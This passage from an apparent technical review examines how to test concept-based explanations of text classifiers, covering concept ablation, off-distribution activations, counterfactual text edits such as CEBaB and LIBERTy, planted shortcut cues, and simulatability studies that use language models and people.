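The choice of replacement value can determine which predictions flip. The average acting score in the five excerpts is 0.8. Replacing every acting score with this average gives each excerpt an output of 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4, so all five are classified as favourable. This flips E3 and E4, a rate of 40%, and leaves unchanged the three excerpts that flipped when acting was set to zero. Setting the score to zero shows how the head classifies an excerpt without praise for the acting, while using the average removes only the information about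 how much praise each excerpt contains. Humour has a flip rate of 0% with either replacement.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes losing a component's information from "spoofing", where the replacement value gives the rest of the network misleading information. It replaces the component's value with the constant that minimizes the network's loss. For the acting concept, any constant above 2/3 flips two predictions and any lower constant flips three, so the least harmful choice flips 40% of predictions. The method reduces spoofing but can't always eliminate it, because every available value may carry some information.

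Setting a concept's score to zero removes the concept under NMF, but ICA centres its scores, so the same edit leaves an average amount of the concept and is usually a milder change. This may explain some of ICA's low flip rate in the benchmark.

### Activations the classifier never meets

Removing a concept can produce an activation that no real text would produce. Li and colleagues use a formula that makes the smallest change needed to bring a concept score to zero:

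h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v

where h is the activation and v the concept vector. Applied to E3, "It has some good jokes", with the acting vector (2, 0, 1), it turns (0, 2, 1) into (−0.4, 2, 0.8). A layer that ends in a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the head has never had to deal with this activation. The formula also removes acting from an excerpt that doesn't mention it, because the acting and humour vectors overlap.

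*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such departures are common. It first gives a geometric argument. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which lies outside. The paper also measures three kinds of intervention on real language models, all of which moved activations away from their natural distribution. One of the three only replaced an activation with a sparse autoencoder's rebuilt version of it, without removing anything.

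A departure from natural activations is harmless if it lies entirely in directions that the later layers ignore, because the rest of the computation stays the same. Other departures can activate parts of the network that natural texts never activate. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, two hidden units identify class A, and a third unit is inactive for every natural input of either class. They changed class B activations by adding the difference between the two classes' averages. The network switched to class A, as expected, but for one of the inputs only the third unit was active. An experimenter who looked only at the output would think that the change had worked through the two units that normally identify class A.

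The objection is weaker for a linear head, which has no hidden units to activate. More can go wrong when several layers follow the point of removal, and the generative models in the ClassifSAE benchmark still had a full transformer block after that point.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. Rejecting interventions that moved an activation too far from natural ones did not work as a safeguard. On a task about "he" and "she", two standard distance measures were worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, where chance is 0.5.

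Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of values that each unit in those layers takes on natural texts with the same output, then restricted the units to those ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual units left their usual range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

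Without planted pathways, the problem was rare in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual range. In a larger Qwen model, a search that avoided the main direction for singular and plural still found interventions that changed the verb, and about 30% of them relied on such units. The models in these experiments chose between two words, so the rates may differ for classifiers. A researcher could still apply the check to any concept whose removal flips many predictions.

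### When the method and the test use the same operation

COCKATIEL ranks concepts by reducing their scores and measuring the change in output. Deletion curves test the ranking with much the same procedure, so a good result is partly due to this overlap. With a linear head, a good result follows almost automatically, because the ranking and the curve are both calculated from the same contributions.

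The test could still have failed. There might have been too few masks to give stable indices, or the concepts might have interacted so strongly that no fixed order worked well. The comparison with a random order also rules out a ranking that is mere noise. Ranking the concepts on one half of the reviews and drawing the curves on the other would make the test stricter, but both steps would still alter only concept scores, so they couldn't show that a change in a score corresponds to a change someone could make in a review.

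HI-Concept raises a similar problem, since its high flip rates partly result from its training. But there is a good reason to reward influence. AI Singapore's summary of the method, *HI-Concept*, describes a sentiment classifier that has learned that "mess" is negative. Since "hot" often appears in "hot mess", a method that looks only for correlations might identify "weather" as a reason for negative predictions. Removing the weather concept doesn't change the predictions, so a reward for influence steers the method away from it.

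However, optimisation can find effects that the classifier doesn't normally depend on. Liu and Chen trained an intervention to produce a particular answer in models with planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that were visible in individual units, between 81% and 100% of the intervention's successes on the "he" and "she" task came mostly through the pathways, although the training used no information about them. Optimising HI-Concept's reward might similarly exploit odd responses in a classifier, so its flip rates need a check on the later layers more than those of a method that doesn't search for large effects.

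### The right effect under the wrong name

A removal test gives the same result whatever label the concept has, so the result can be misleading. In the five-excerpt example, removing either of the SVD concepts, general praise or the contrast between acting and humour (1, −1, 0), flips two of the five predictions.

Removing the contrast flips E4, "I laughed all the way through", from unfavourable to favourable. E4 scores −2 on the contrast, so setting the score to zero raises the first number in the activation by 2 and lowers the second by 2. In terms of the NMF concepts, this adds one unit of acting and removes one unit of humour. The added acting is what changes the prediction, so the flip doesn't prove that the classifier penalises humour. A check for unnatural activations wouldn't catch this, because the result, (2, 2, 2), is also the activation of "A decent cast and decent jokes". Negative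 scores need particular care because removing one adds something to the text's activation.

Real concepts can also have misleading names. *Unveiling Decision-Making* describes a story about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball, which one classifier labelled World instead of Sports. ClassifSAE found two active concepts associated with sport and one with world events. Word attributions suggested that the world-events concept was responding to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency whose stories often belonged to the World category. Removing the concept might well restore the right label, and a reader would then conclude that the classifier had responded to the international side of the match. The attributions are noisy, but if they are right, the classifier had responded mainly to the agency's name.

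### Testing the tests

There are many ways to remove a concept and measure the result, so the measures themselves need to be checked. Li and colleagues did this with methods from psychological testing, using 200 concepts from a language model with 70 million parameters. They changed each activation either by removing the concept or by taking a tiny step along its vector. They then measured the change in the training loss, the whole set of output probabilities, the score of the predicted word or the score of the correct word. They left out one of the eight combinations because it was too slow to compute, which left seven measures of faithfulness.

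They ran every measure twice to see whether it gave the same answer, then compared its results across ten batches of text. A reliable measure should give high values to the same concepts in each batch. They required a score of at least 0.9 on both checks. The measure that combined a tiny step with the change in loss scored below 0.9 across batches, so they dropped it.

They also checked whether the remaining measures agreed with one another, as they should if all of them measure faithfulness. The average correlation was about 0.5, which on their scale means that two measures typically put about three out of four pairs of concepts in the same order. Measures agreed more when they changed the activation in the same way or measured the output in the same way. Other layers and a version of GPT-2 gave similar results, but both models are tiny by current standards.

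This moderate agreement is a good reason to report more than one measure. If a concept ranks near the top for both flip rate and gradient, the conclusion doesn't depend on one method. But even measures that agreed perfectly could share a mistake, because they all start from the same concept vector and change the same layer. Li and colleagues couldn't test for this because they had no concepts whose true role they knew in advance. Researchers could run such a test by planting concepts with known effects in a text classifier, as Liu and Chen planted pathways in language models.

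## Testing concepts by changing the text

Editing the text tests a concept's label, whereas removing the concept inside the model does not. If a classifier relies on praise for the acting, taking that praise out of a review should change the output. A natural edit is also less likely than internal removal to produce an activation that no real text would, because the encoder computes the activation from words a reviewer might use.

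The researcher first states the concept precisely enough for someone else to edit texts with it. "Praise for the acting" is better than "acting", which would also cover complaints. An editor changes only that idea in a set of texts, and the researcher subtracts the classifier's output for each original from its output for the edited version. The researcher can then compare this difference with the change the explanation implies. Control edits alter the same number of words elsewhere, to show how much the output changes after any edit of that size.

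### One edited film review

The head of the first film-review classifier doubles the first number in the activation and subtracts three times the second. Suppose a researcher still can't choose between the labels "praise for the acting" and "strong adjectives" for the first concept. The numbers for the edited reviews are invented.

| Review | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "The acting is superb. The plot drags. We saw it on a rainy Tuesday." | (3, 1, 2) | 3 |
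| The same, with "scenery" for "acting" | (0.5, 1, 2) | −2 |
| Control: the same as the original, with "Thursday" for "Tuesday" | (2.9, 1, 2) | 2.8 |

If the concept is praise for the acting, the edit should lower its score from 3 to 0 and the output by 6. If the concept is strong adjectives, the edit should change neither. The output falls by 5, so the first label's prediction is off by 1 and the second's by 5. The control edit changes the output by only 0.2. "Praise for the acting" is the better label, although the remaining score of 0.5 suggests that the concept also responds slightly to other praise.

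It helps to record the concept score as well as the output. Here the score falls by 2.5, which accounts for the whole change in output. If the output had fallen by 5 while the score stayed at 3, praise for the acting would affect the output, but through some other concept. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* helps with part of this check by letting users type in their own text and see whether it activates a concept.

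Recording the score also partly answers an objection to edit-based tests of the explanations that language models give for their own answers. After an edit, a model may base its new prediction on a different part of the text, and comparing only inputs with outputs would not reveal this (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026, *NeuroFaith*).

### CEBaB

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowdworkers to edit real restaurant reviews. The workers expanded 2,299 originals into 15,089 texts by making the food, service, ambience or noise positive, negative or unmentioned, while trying to keep everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

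The measured effect of an edit is

f(edited review) − f(original review)

where f gives the classifier's probability for each star rating. With five ratings, the effect is a list of five changes. An explanation method has to predict that list, and its error is the average distance between the predicted and measured lists. Abraham and colleagues used three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the lists, size difference compares only their lengths, and Euclidean distance depends on both. The table gives the errors for a BERT classifier, where lower is better.

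| Method | Euclidean | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Average difference | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The similar-review method, a simple baseline, uses a program to predict the four aspects of the original review, finds another real review with the aspects that the edited one should have, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. S-Learner fits a simple regression from the predicted aspects to the outputs. The average-difference method compares the mean outputs for reviews with and without the concept. None of these three methods uses the classifier's internals, yet together they beat or roughly match the methods that do. INLP, which removes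 the directions that linear probes use to detect a concept, estimates the direction of an edit's effect well but its size badly. CausaLM, which trains a second network to lack the concept, is no better than S-Learner on any of the three measures.

ConceptSHAP does worse than random guessing on two measures, but Abraham and colleagues tested it with vectors trained on the labelled aspects instead of the concepts it normally discovers. They used the same kind of vectors for TCAV. The vector for food separates reviews that mention food from reviews that don't, so it isn't designed to distinguish praise from complaints. Neither method received the direction of the edit, and it is hard to predict whether a rating will rise or fall without knowing whether the food got better or worse. These results are therefore weak evidence of how ConceptSHAP's own concepts would perform.

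The four aspects had completeness scores above 0.9 for every classifier, but the importance scores that ConceptSHAP calculated from them still predicted the effects of edits badly. This adds to the doubts about completeness.

The benchmark also shows why explanations should be compared with the classifier's behaviour instead of people's. When service changed from negative to positive, people's ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, but BERT's rose by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT has to reflect the larger change in BERT's ratings.

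Human edits can change more than the intended concept. In one pair meant to differ only in what it said about ambience, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" became "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the rating went from one star to five. In 176 cases, the dataset has two separate edits of the same review with the same goal. The resulting ratings mostly differed by no more than one star. This noise is tolerable in an average over thousands of edits but could be serious in a test with only twenty.

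### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits much more cheaply. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) prompts a language model to change one concept while holding fixed the related concepts that could distort the comparison. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) uses such edits to check language models' explanations of their own answers. In a test of social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence on the answers.

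A language model may also tidy up a text without being asked. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to change only whether a film review full of typos started with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos. The review's score from a model that rates text quality rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should have no effect.

Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original first-letter property but leaves the typos corrected, and its score is again −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, zero. When they added typos to more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

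Rewriting twice works if the unintended changes are equally likely whether the concept is being added or removed, and if their effect on the output adds to the concept's. Correcting every typo meets the first condition. If the language model made reviews longer whenever it added praise and shorter whenever it removed praise, the change in length would not cancel out. Control edits and reading a sample of the rewrites are therefore still useful.

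*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) checks each edit automatically. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second of two sentences, and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false. Another model edits texts to remove a pattern, the program checks that the pattern is gone, and a third model judges whether the correct label has stayed the same. The researchers audited 100 accepted edits and found that the correct label was unchanged in 94.

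They applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns were associated with the labels in the data, but the edits showed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of its associated label tenfold, yet neither classifier relied on it.

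None of the 13 word patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on film reviews had a significant effect. They expected this, since the task measures sentiment words. The classifier may still use sentiment, because each edit had to keep the review's sentiment. If "superb" disappeared, other praise could remain or take its place. This design suits concepts that should be irrelevant, such as the day of the viewing. To test praise for the acting, a researcher has to allow edits that change the correct label.

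Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed. When several patterns occurred together, they usually removed all of them at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

### Texts generated from known causes

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate both versions of a text from scratch. They write equations for how concepts influence one another, draw a value for each concept, and have GPT-4o turn the values into a text of roughly 300 words. To make the counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate those that depend on it, and generate a new text with the same author profile and outline. The three datasets contain 3,247 pairs in total and cover nurses' risk of violence at work, diagnoses from medical forum posts, and job applicants' personal statements.

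Toker and colleagues measure the error distance, which is an average of CEBaB's three distances, and order-faithfulness, which is how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes. The best method looks for a similar text that already has the changed concept, using an encoder trained on the same task. Its average error was 0.34, and its order-faithfulness was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Counterfactuals written by a language model had an average error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. LEACE, which erases a concept from the activations, scored 0.65 and 0.46 on the same measures, but it could be run on only one dataset.

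ConceptSHAP was tested only on its overall ranking of concepts. For one classifier of medical posts, the three concepts with the largest effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. ConceptSHAP's top three were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness. It also found only one of the top three for a classifier of workplace violence.

Language-model counterfactuals had outperformed matching on CEBaB, so the ranking of the methods reversed. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps when methods are judged against human edits.

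*LIBERTy*'s effects also need a different interpretation. In the job-applicant data, gender influences an applicant's quality only through factors such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can change the education described in the new text. A classifier that ignored gender completely could then give a different prediction, and the benchmark would count this as an effect of gender. This definition is reasonable for studying the consequences of gender in the simulated world, but CEBaB's rule of changing only one thing is more suitable for checking whether a classifier uses a concept called "gender".

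### Planted cues

Edits measure the effect of a concept that somebody has already named. To test whether an extraction method finds what a classifier uses, a researcher needs to know the answer in advance, and can do so by planting it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for word attributions. They enlarged two sets of film reviews and a set of online comments by 20%, adding copies of texts with invented words inserted. The invented words decided the labels of these copies.

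They confirmed in two ways that the classifiers had learned the cue. First, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts where the cue decided the label. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on these texts, so nothing else in the texts could have given the answer. Second, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

Each cue was a single word, a word that counted only if another word was also present, or a pair of words whose order decided the label. The table shows what share of the top-ranked words in IMDB film reviews belonged to the cue. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the classifier near one text.

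| Attribution and classifier | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient size, recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input, recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME, recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For the recurrent network, gradient times input always found a single planted word but scored only 0.35 when the cue needed context. A method that succeeds on an easy cue can therefore fail on a slightly harder one, or on another kind of network. These figures are for words, so they don't count against using gradient times input to rank concepts under a linear head.

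### Have concepts passed such a test?

Researchers have run related tests on concepts, but mostly outside excerpt-based methods. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* tested ConceptSHAP on artificial images in which only five shapes determined the category. The top examples for each discovered concept all contained one of those shapes. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted background sounds and counted a cue as learned only if the classifier did significantly better when the sound was present. It also ran the extraction on classifiers trained without the planted sound, to check for false alarms.

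The closest tests on text use short biographies in which gender and profession are correlated. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that some of the sparse-autoencoder features with large effects on a profession classifier responded to medicine or academia, and others to "he" or to female names. A person can switch off the gender features and check whether the classifier still recognises professions when gender no longer predicts them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this test on three language models, again selecting the gender features by hand.

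*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) includes an automated version that can choose the features with a probe trained to predict gender. This tests whether the features isolate gender well enough to remove it, but not whether someone who hadn't suspected gender would discover it from the explanation.

There seems to be no published planted-cue test of concepts built from excerpts, as in COCKATIEL, though one would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could add reviews containing "we saw it at the cinema on a Tuesday" or the same sentence with "Friday", and label them according to the day. After confirming that the classifier had learned this rule, the researcher would extract concepts and check whether the two days appeared as separate concepts and ranked first for the reviews that contained them. With Bastings and colleagues' proportions, only a sixth of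 all the reviews would contain the cue, so a lower rank across the whole dataset would not be a failure.

The test also needs a second classifier, trained on the same sentences but with days unrelated to the label. Its Tuesday excerpts might still form a group because they are nearly identical, but that group should rank near the bottom. If it ranked as high as it did for the first classifier, the method would be responding to repeated wording rather than to what the classifier uses.

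Cues made of two words would be harder for excerpt methods. Bastings and colleagues placed the words up to 50 tokens apart, so cutting a review into sentences would often put them in different excerpts, and neither word alone predicts the label.

Planted cues are usually simpler than natural ones, because they decide the label every time and use distinctive words. A method that misses a planted cue is unlikely to find weaker ones, so missing it is more informative than finding it. Some natural cues are almost as simple, though. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

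*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants more diffuse cues, which could make the test harder. It joins beer reviews about palate to reviews about aroma with the same rating, so a classifier meant to judge the palate can use opinions about the aroma instead. No single word marks this cue, since reviewers can praise a smell in many ways, and an extraction method would have to group that varied praise into one concept. Researchers also wouldn't know the correct ranking in advance, because the classifier could rely on both subjects. They would need to edit the aroma and palate passages separately to find out how much each affects the prediction.

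## Testing whether the concepts help someone predict the classifier

A simulatability test measures how well someone who has seen the concepts can predict the classifier's output on new texts, including its mistakes. Removing a concept or editing a text also shows how the classifier behaves, but doesn't involve the people who will read the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the person predicts the output for a new text, from counterfactual simulation, where the person sees a text, its output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an edited version of that text.

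### How the test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a forward test, in which people predict the classifier's output, that avoids several easy mistakes. They tested people only on texts whose explanations those people hadn't seen, because an explanation can give away the answer, as LIME's can by showing its estimate of the class probabilities. They first tested people who had studied examples without explanations, then added explanations to the same examples and repeated the test. Everyone had to make a prediction for every text, so a method that explained only a few texts well gained no advantage. The test texts were chosen so that the classifier misclassified about half of them.

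On an ordinary sample, people can often predict a classifier's output by judging the texts themselves. If a film-review classifier is 90% accurate, someone who correctly judges whether each review is favourable will match it 90% of the time without using the explanation, which can then add at most 10 percentage points. The same strategy scores 50% on a sample where the classifier is wrong about half the texts, though few classifiers are wrong that often on an ordinary sample.

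Four of the five excerpts from the earlier example make a small balanced test if we treat each one as a whole review. All four are praise, so their true label is "favourable". The classifier labels "The lead is convincing" (E1) and "The acting is superb" (E2) correctly, but labels "It has some good jokes" (E3) and "I laughed all the way through" (E4) unfavourable. A reader who goes by the true label predicts two of the four outputs correctly, while a reader who knows that the classifier labels a review favourable only if it praises the acting, and that humour has no effect, predicts all four.

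In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues divide the test into three phases. In the introduction, the simulator (a person or, in their experiments, a language model) receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the important concepts for each class. In the learning phase, it receives 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each prediction. In the last phase, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without any explanations. The score is the share of these predictions that match the classifier's. The classifier misclassifies half of the 40 texts, which are divided at random between the last two phases.

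A score on balanced texts, half of which the classifier gets right and half wrong, doesn't estimate how often someone would predict the classifier correctly in everyday use. For example, a simulator that matches 90% of the classifier's correct predictions and 50% of its errors scores 0.7 on balanced texts. If the classifier is 90% accurate on ordinary texts, the same simulator would match 86% of its predictions on them.

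### ConSim's ranking

Poché and colleagues used four datasets: biographies from ten professions, film reviews from IMDB and from Rotten Tomatoes, and tweets labelled by emotion. They explained five classifiers: DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), the language model T5, a version of each with an added ReLU, and Llama-3-8B. They compared five ways of extracting concepts and two baselines, one that treated each number in the activation as a concept and one that gave no explanation. GPT-4o-mini was the simulator in the main experiments, which covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7.

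Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, partly because choosing among ten professions is harder than choosing between two labels. Poché and colleagues therefore compared methods only when everything else was the same. A method beats another if it wins at least half of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. Methods are ranked by how many others they beat. The table shows the ranks with GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is best.

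| Dataset | NMF | Sparse autoencoder | ICA | Single numbers | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| IMDB | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Tweets | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

NMF came first on every dataset, although it worked only on the two classifiers with an added ReLU. PCA and SVD ranked below giving the simulator no explanation overall, so their concepts usually made its predictions worse. On IMDB, giving no explanation worked better than every method except NMF. NMF also came first with two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a smaller set of experiments. But agreement among language models doesn't show that people would rank the methods the same way, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no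 proof of this.

Describing a concept by its top words worked better overall than using a label chosen from a list proposed by o1, another language model. On IMDB, the labels did worse than no explanation.

Explanations clearly helped only when the prompts hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini did about as well without explanations as with them. Poché and colleagues suspect that it classified the texts itself without using the concepts. Hiding the names was meant to prevent this by making GPT-4o-mini work out what each class was.

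One of the published prompts for the biographies lists two important concepts for "dentist". The top words of one are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". This concept is potentially useful because it suggests that Indian names and places make the classifier more likely to predict "dentist", which would be hard to guess from the task. The other concept's top words are "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", which add little to the class name. For nine of the ten professions in the prompt, the name of the profession is among the top words of an important concept, so a reader could identify those classes even if the prompt hid their names.

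### High scores without explanations

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiments with four simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They used six datasets, with one ready-made classifier for each, and drew 50 random selections of texts instead of 5. For two datasets with 28 classes each, they limited every test to three classes that the classifier often confused. They also tested word attributions and written rationales. They replaced NMF with Semi-NMF because the activations could be negative.

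With Qwen as the simulator, the ranking was broadly the same. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and Semi-NMF ranked above no explanation, while PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom. But the differences were tiny when the simulator knew the class names. In the main comparison, the sparse autoencoder beat each rival method 60% to 66% of the time, but its average lead, which a ranking based on wins doesn't show, was only 0.013 to 0.018, or one or two predictions in a hundred.

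The simulators also did well with almost no information. Given only the task description and the class names, without a single example of the classifier's behaviour, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. On balanced texts, the score is

½a + ½e

where a is the share of the classifier's correct predictions that the simulator matches, and e is the share of its errors that the simulator matches. A simulator that always gives the true label has a = 1 and e = 0, so it scores 0.5. For a score of 0.7, a and e must add up to 1.4. Since a can't exceed 1, the simulator must match at least 40% of the errors, and if it matches only 90% of the correct predictions, it must match half of the errors.

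The simulator can't have learned the classifier's errors from the prompt. It probably predicts them because different language models find the same texts difficult. Both the classifier and the simulator could mistake a surgeon's biography for a physician's if it mostly describes a general practice. Some of the "errors" may also be correct predictions on mislabelled texts, which a good simulator would match by classifying the texts correctly. A score of 0.7 can be the baseline on these datasets, so it isn't enough to show that somebody has understood the classifier.

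IMDB has the opposite problem. All four simulators agreed with the true label more than 90% of the time when they received only the class names, and adding a list of concepts for each class didn't change this. They agreed with the classifier only about half the time, which suggests that they were judging the reviews themselves, even when they had the concepts.

Other results also suggest that the simulators mostly relied on what they already knew:

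- Different prompts led to the same prediction between 77% and 90% of the time, even when one prompt contained explanations and the other only class names.
- Concepts raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by only one to three points in most cases. Llama's average score fell with every kind of explanation.
- Telling Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it would otherwise disagree, generally lowered its scores.

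The quality of the concepts made surprisingly little difference to the scores. In a test on the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", the average score was 0.712 with concepts from either the sparse autoencoder or SVD. Yet the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" had top words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", and counted in favour of the class, while SVD's had "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty", and counted against it. Someone trying to learn how the classifier identifies dentists would find SVD's concept misleading, or at best unhelpful.

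Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, a set of online comments, where the simulator had to separate close categories such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that simulators need explanations only when they can't easily classify the texts themselves. Poché and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that the simulators ignore explanations.

The 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* raises a similar concern about tests in which a language model uses a written description to predict when a concept is active. A high score may reflect the model's skill at finding patterns more than the quality of the description.

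### Hidden names can reward a translation key

To check whether hiding the class names solves the problem, Poché and colleagues created a deliberately useless explanation in which each class has one concept, the name of the class itself. When the prompt shows the real names, this explanation links "surgeon" to "surgeon", and the average score differs from the score without explanations by only 0.002.

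When the class names were hidden, the same explanation beat every real method. Its average lead ranged from 0.022 over the sparse autoencoder to 0.138 over no explanation. It contains nothing about how the classifier works, but it reveals that "Class_0" means "surgeon". The simulator can then classify the texts as usual.

These figures imply that the sparse autoencoder's concepts raised the score by about 0.116, or roughly 84% of the gain from the translation key. Some of the concepts' gain may come from real information about the classifier, but the score doesn't show how much. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, since "teeth" identifies dentists almost as well as "dentist" does.

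This makes NMF's first place in *ConSim* less convincing. Explanations clearly helped there only when the class names were hidden, and NMF's top words in the published prompt name nearly every class. NMF may produce the most useful concepts, or it may just be good at finding one concept per class. Running the translation key on the original experiments would help settle which is true.

Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the classifier's errors, adding a baseline that reveals the class names, and using new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from prior knowledge. They also recommend favoring better simulators, repeating the test enough times to get stable results, and reporting each simulator's results separately, with the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.

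The classifier with a planted cue, described in the previous section, would suit the last of these. If it always labels reviews that mention Tuesday as favourable, a simulator has no reason to guess this without the explanation. Another useful control would give the simulator the right concepts with their effects reversed, so that praise for the acting appears to count against a film. If the score doesn't fall, the simulator isn't using the explanation. It would also help to report a and e separately, since a single score can't show whether an explanation helped with the errors.

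All four simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to larger models. A stronger model might use the concepts better. It might also label the texts more accurately, which would push its score on balanced texts towards 0.5 unless it ignored its own labels when predicting the classifier's.

### Tests with people

People might use explanations differently than small language models do, but there is little evidence on this. Hase and Bansal tested 32 students, who made more than 2,100 predictions about classifiers of film-review sentences and income records. The study compared five explanation methods, including LIME and a classifier that explains its predictions with similar training examples. None of the five extracted concepts from excerpts.

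On film reviews, people correctly predicted 63% of the classifier's outputs before seeing explanations. The best method raised this by 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so no method clearly helped. Showing people similar examples did help in counterfactual tests, where it raised accuracy by 9.5 points across the two kinds of data. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may be useful only when people can look at them beside the text.

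Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the classifier's prediction. Higher ratings didn't reliably go with greater accuracy in predicting the classifier's output. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Asking people whether an explanation is helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they can predict the classifier.

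Sun and colleagues tested whether concepts help people predict the output of ECO-Concept, the self-explaining classifier that divides each word's attention among concepts. They recruited 24 people and used 20 beer reviews and 20 news stories. The table shows how often people predicted the output correctly.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
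| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Every method helped people predict the classifier, and ECO-Concept scored highest on both datasets. But three people answered each question, which gives about 60 answers for each method on each dataset, so ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL is about one answer on beer reviews and two on news stories. The evidence that both methods beat no explanation is much stronger than the evidence that one beats the other.

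The design also made the task easier than Hase and Bansal's. People saw the explanation of the same text whose class they had to predict, including how much each concept contributed to the classes. They could add up the contributions to get the answer without learning anything that would help with the next text. The classifiers were right about 80% to 90% of the texts, so people could also do well by judging the texts and ignoring the explanations. The study shows that people can read these displays, but it can't show that they learned how the classifiers work.

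People's confidence didn't rise with their accuracy. On beer reviews, COCKATIEL's explanations raised accuracy by 16 points, but people were least confident with them (4.13) and most confident with no explanation (4.52).

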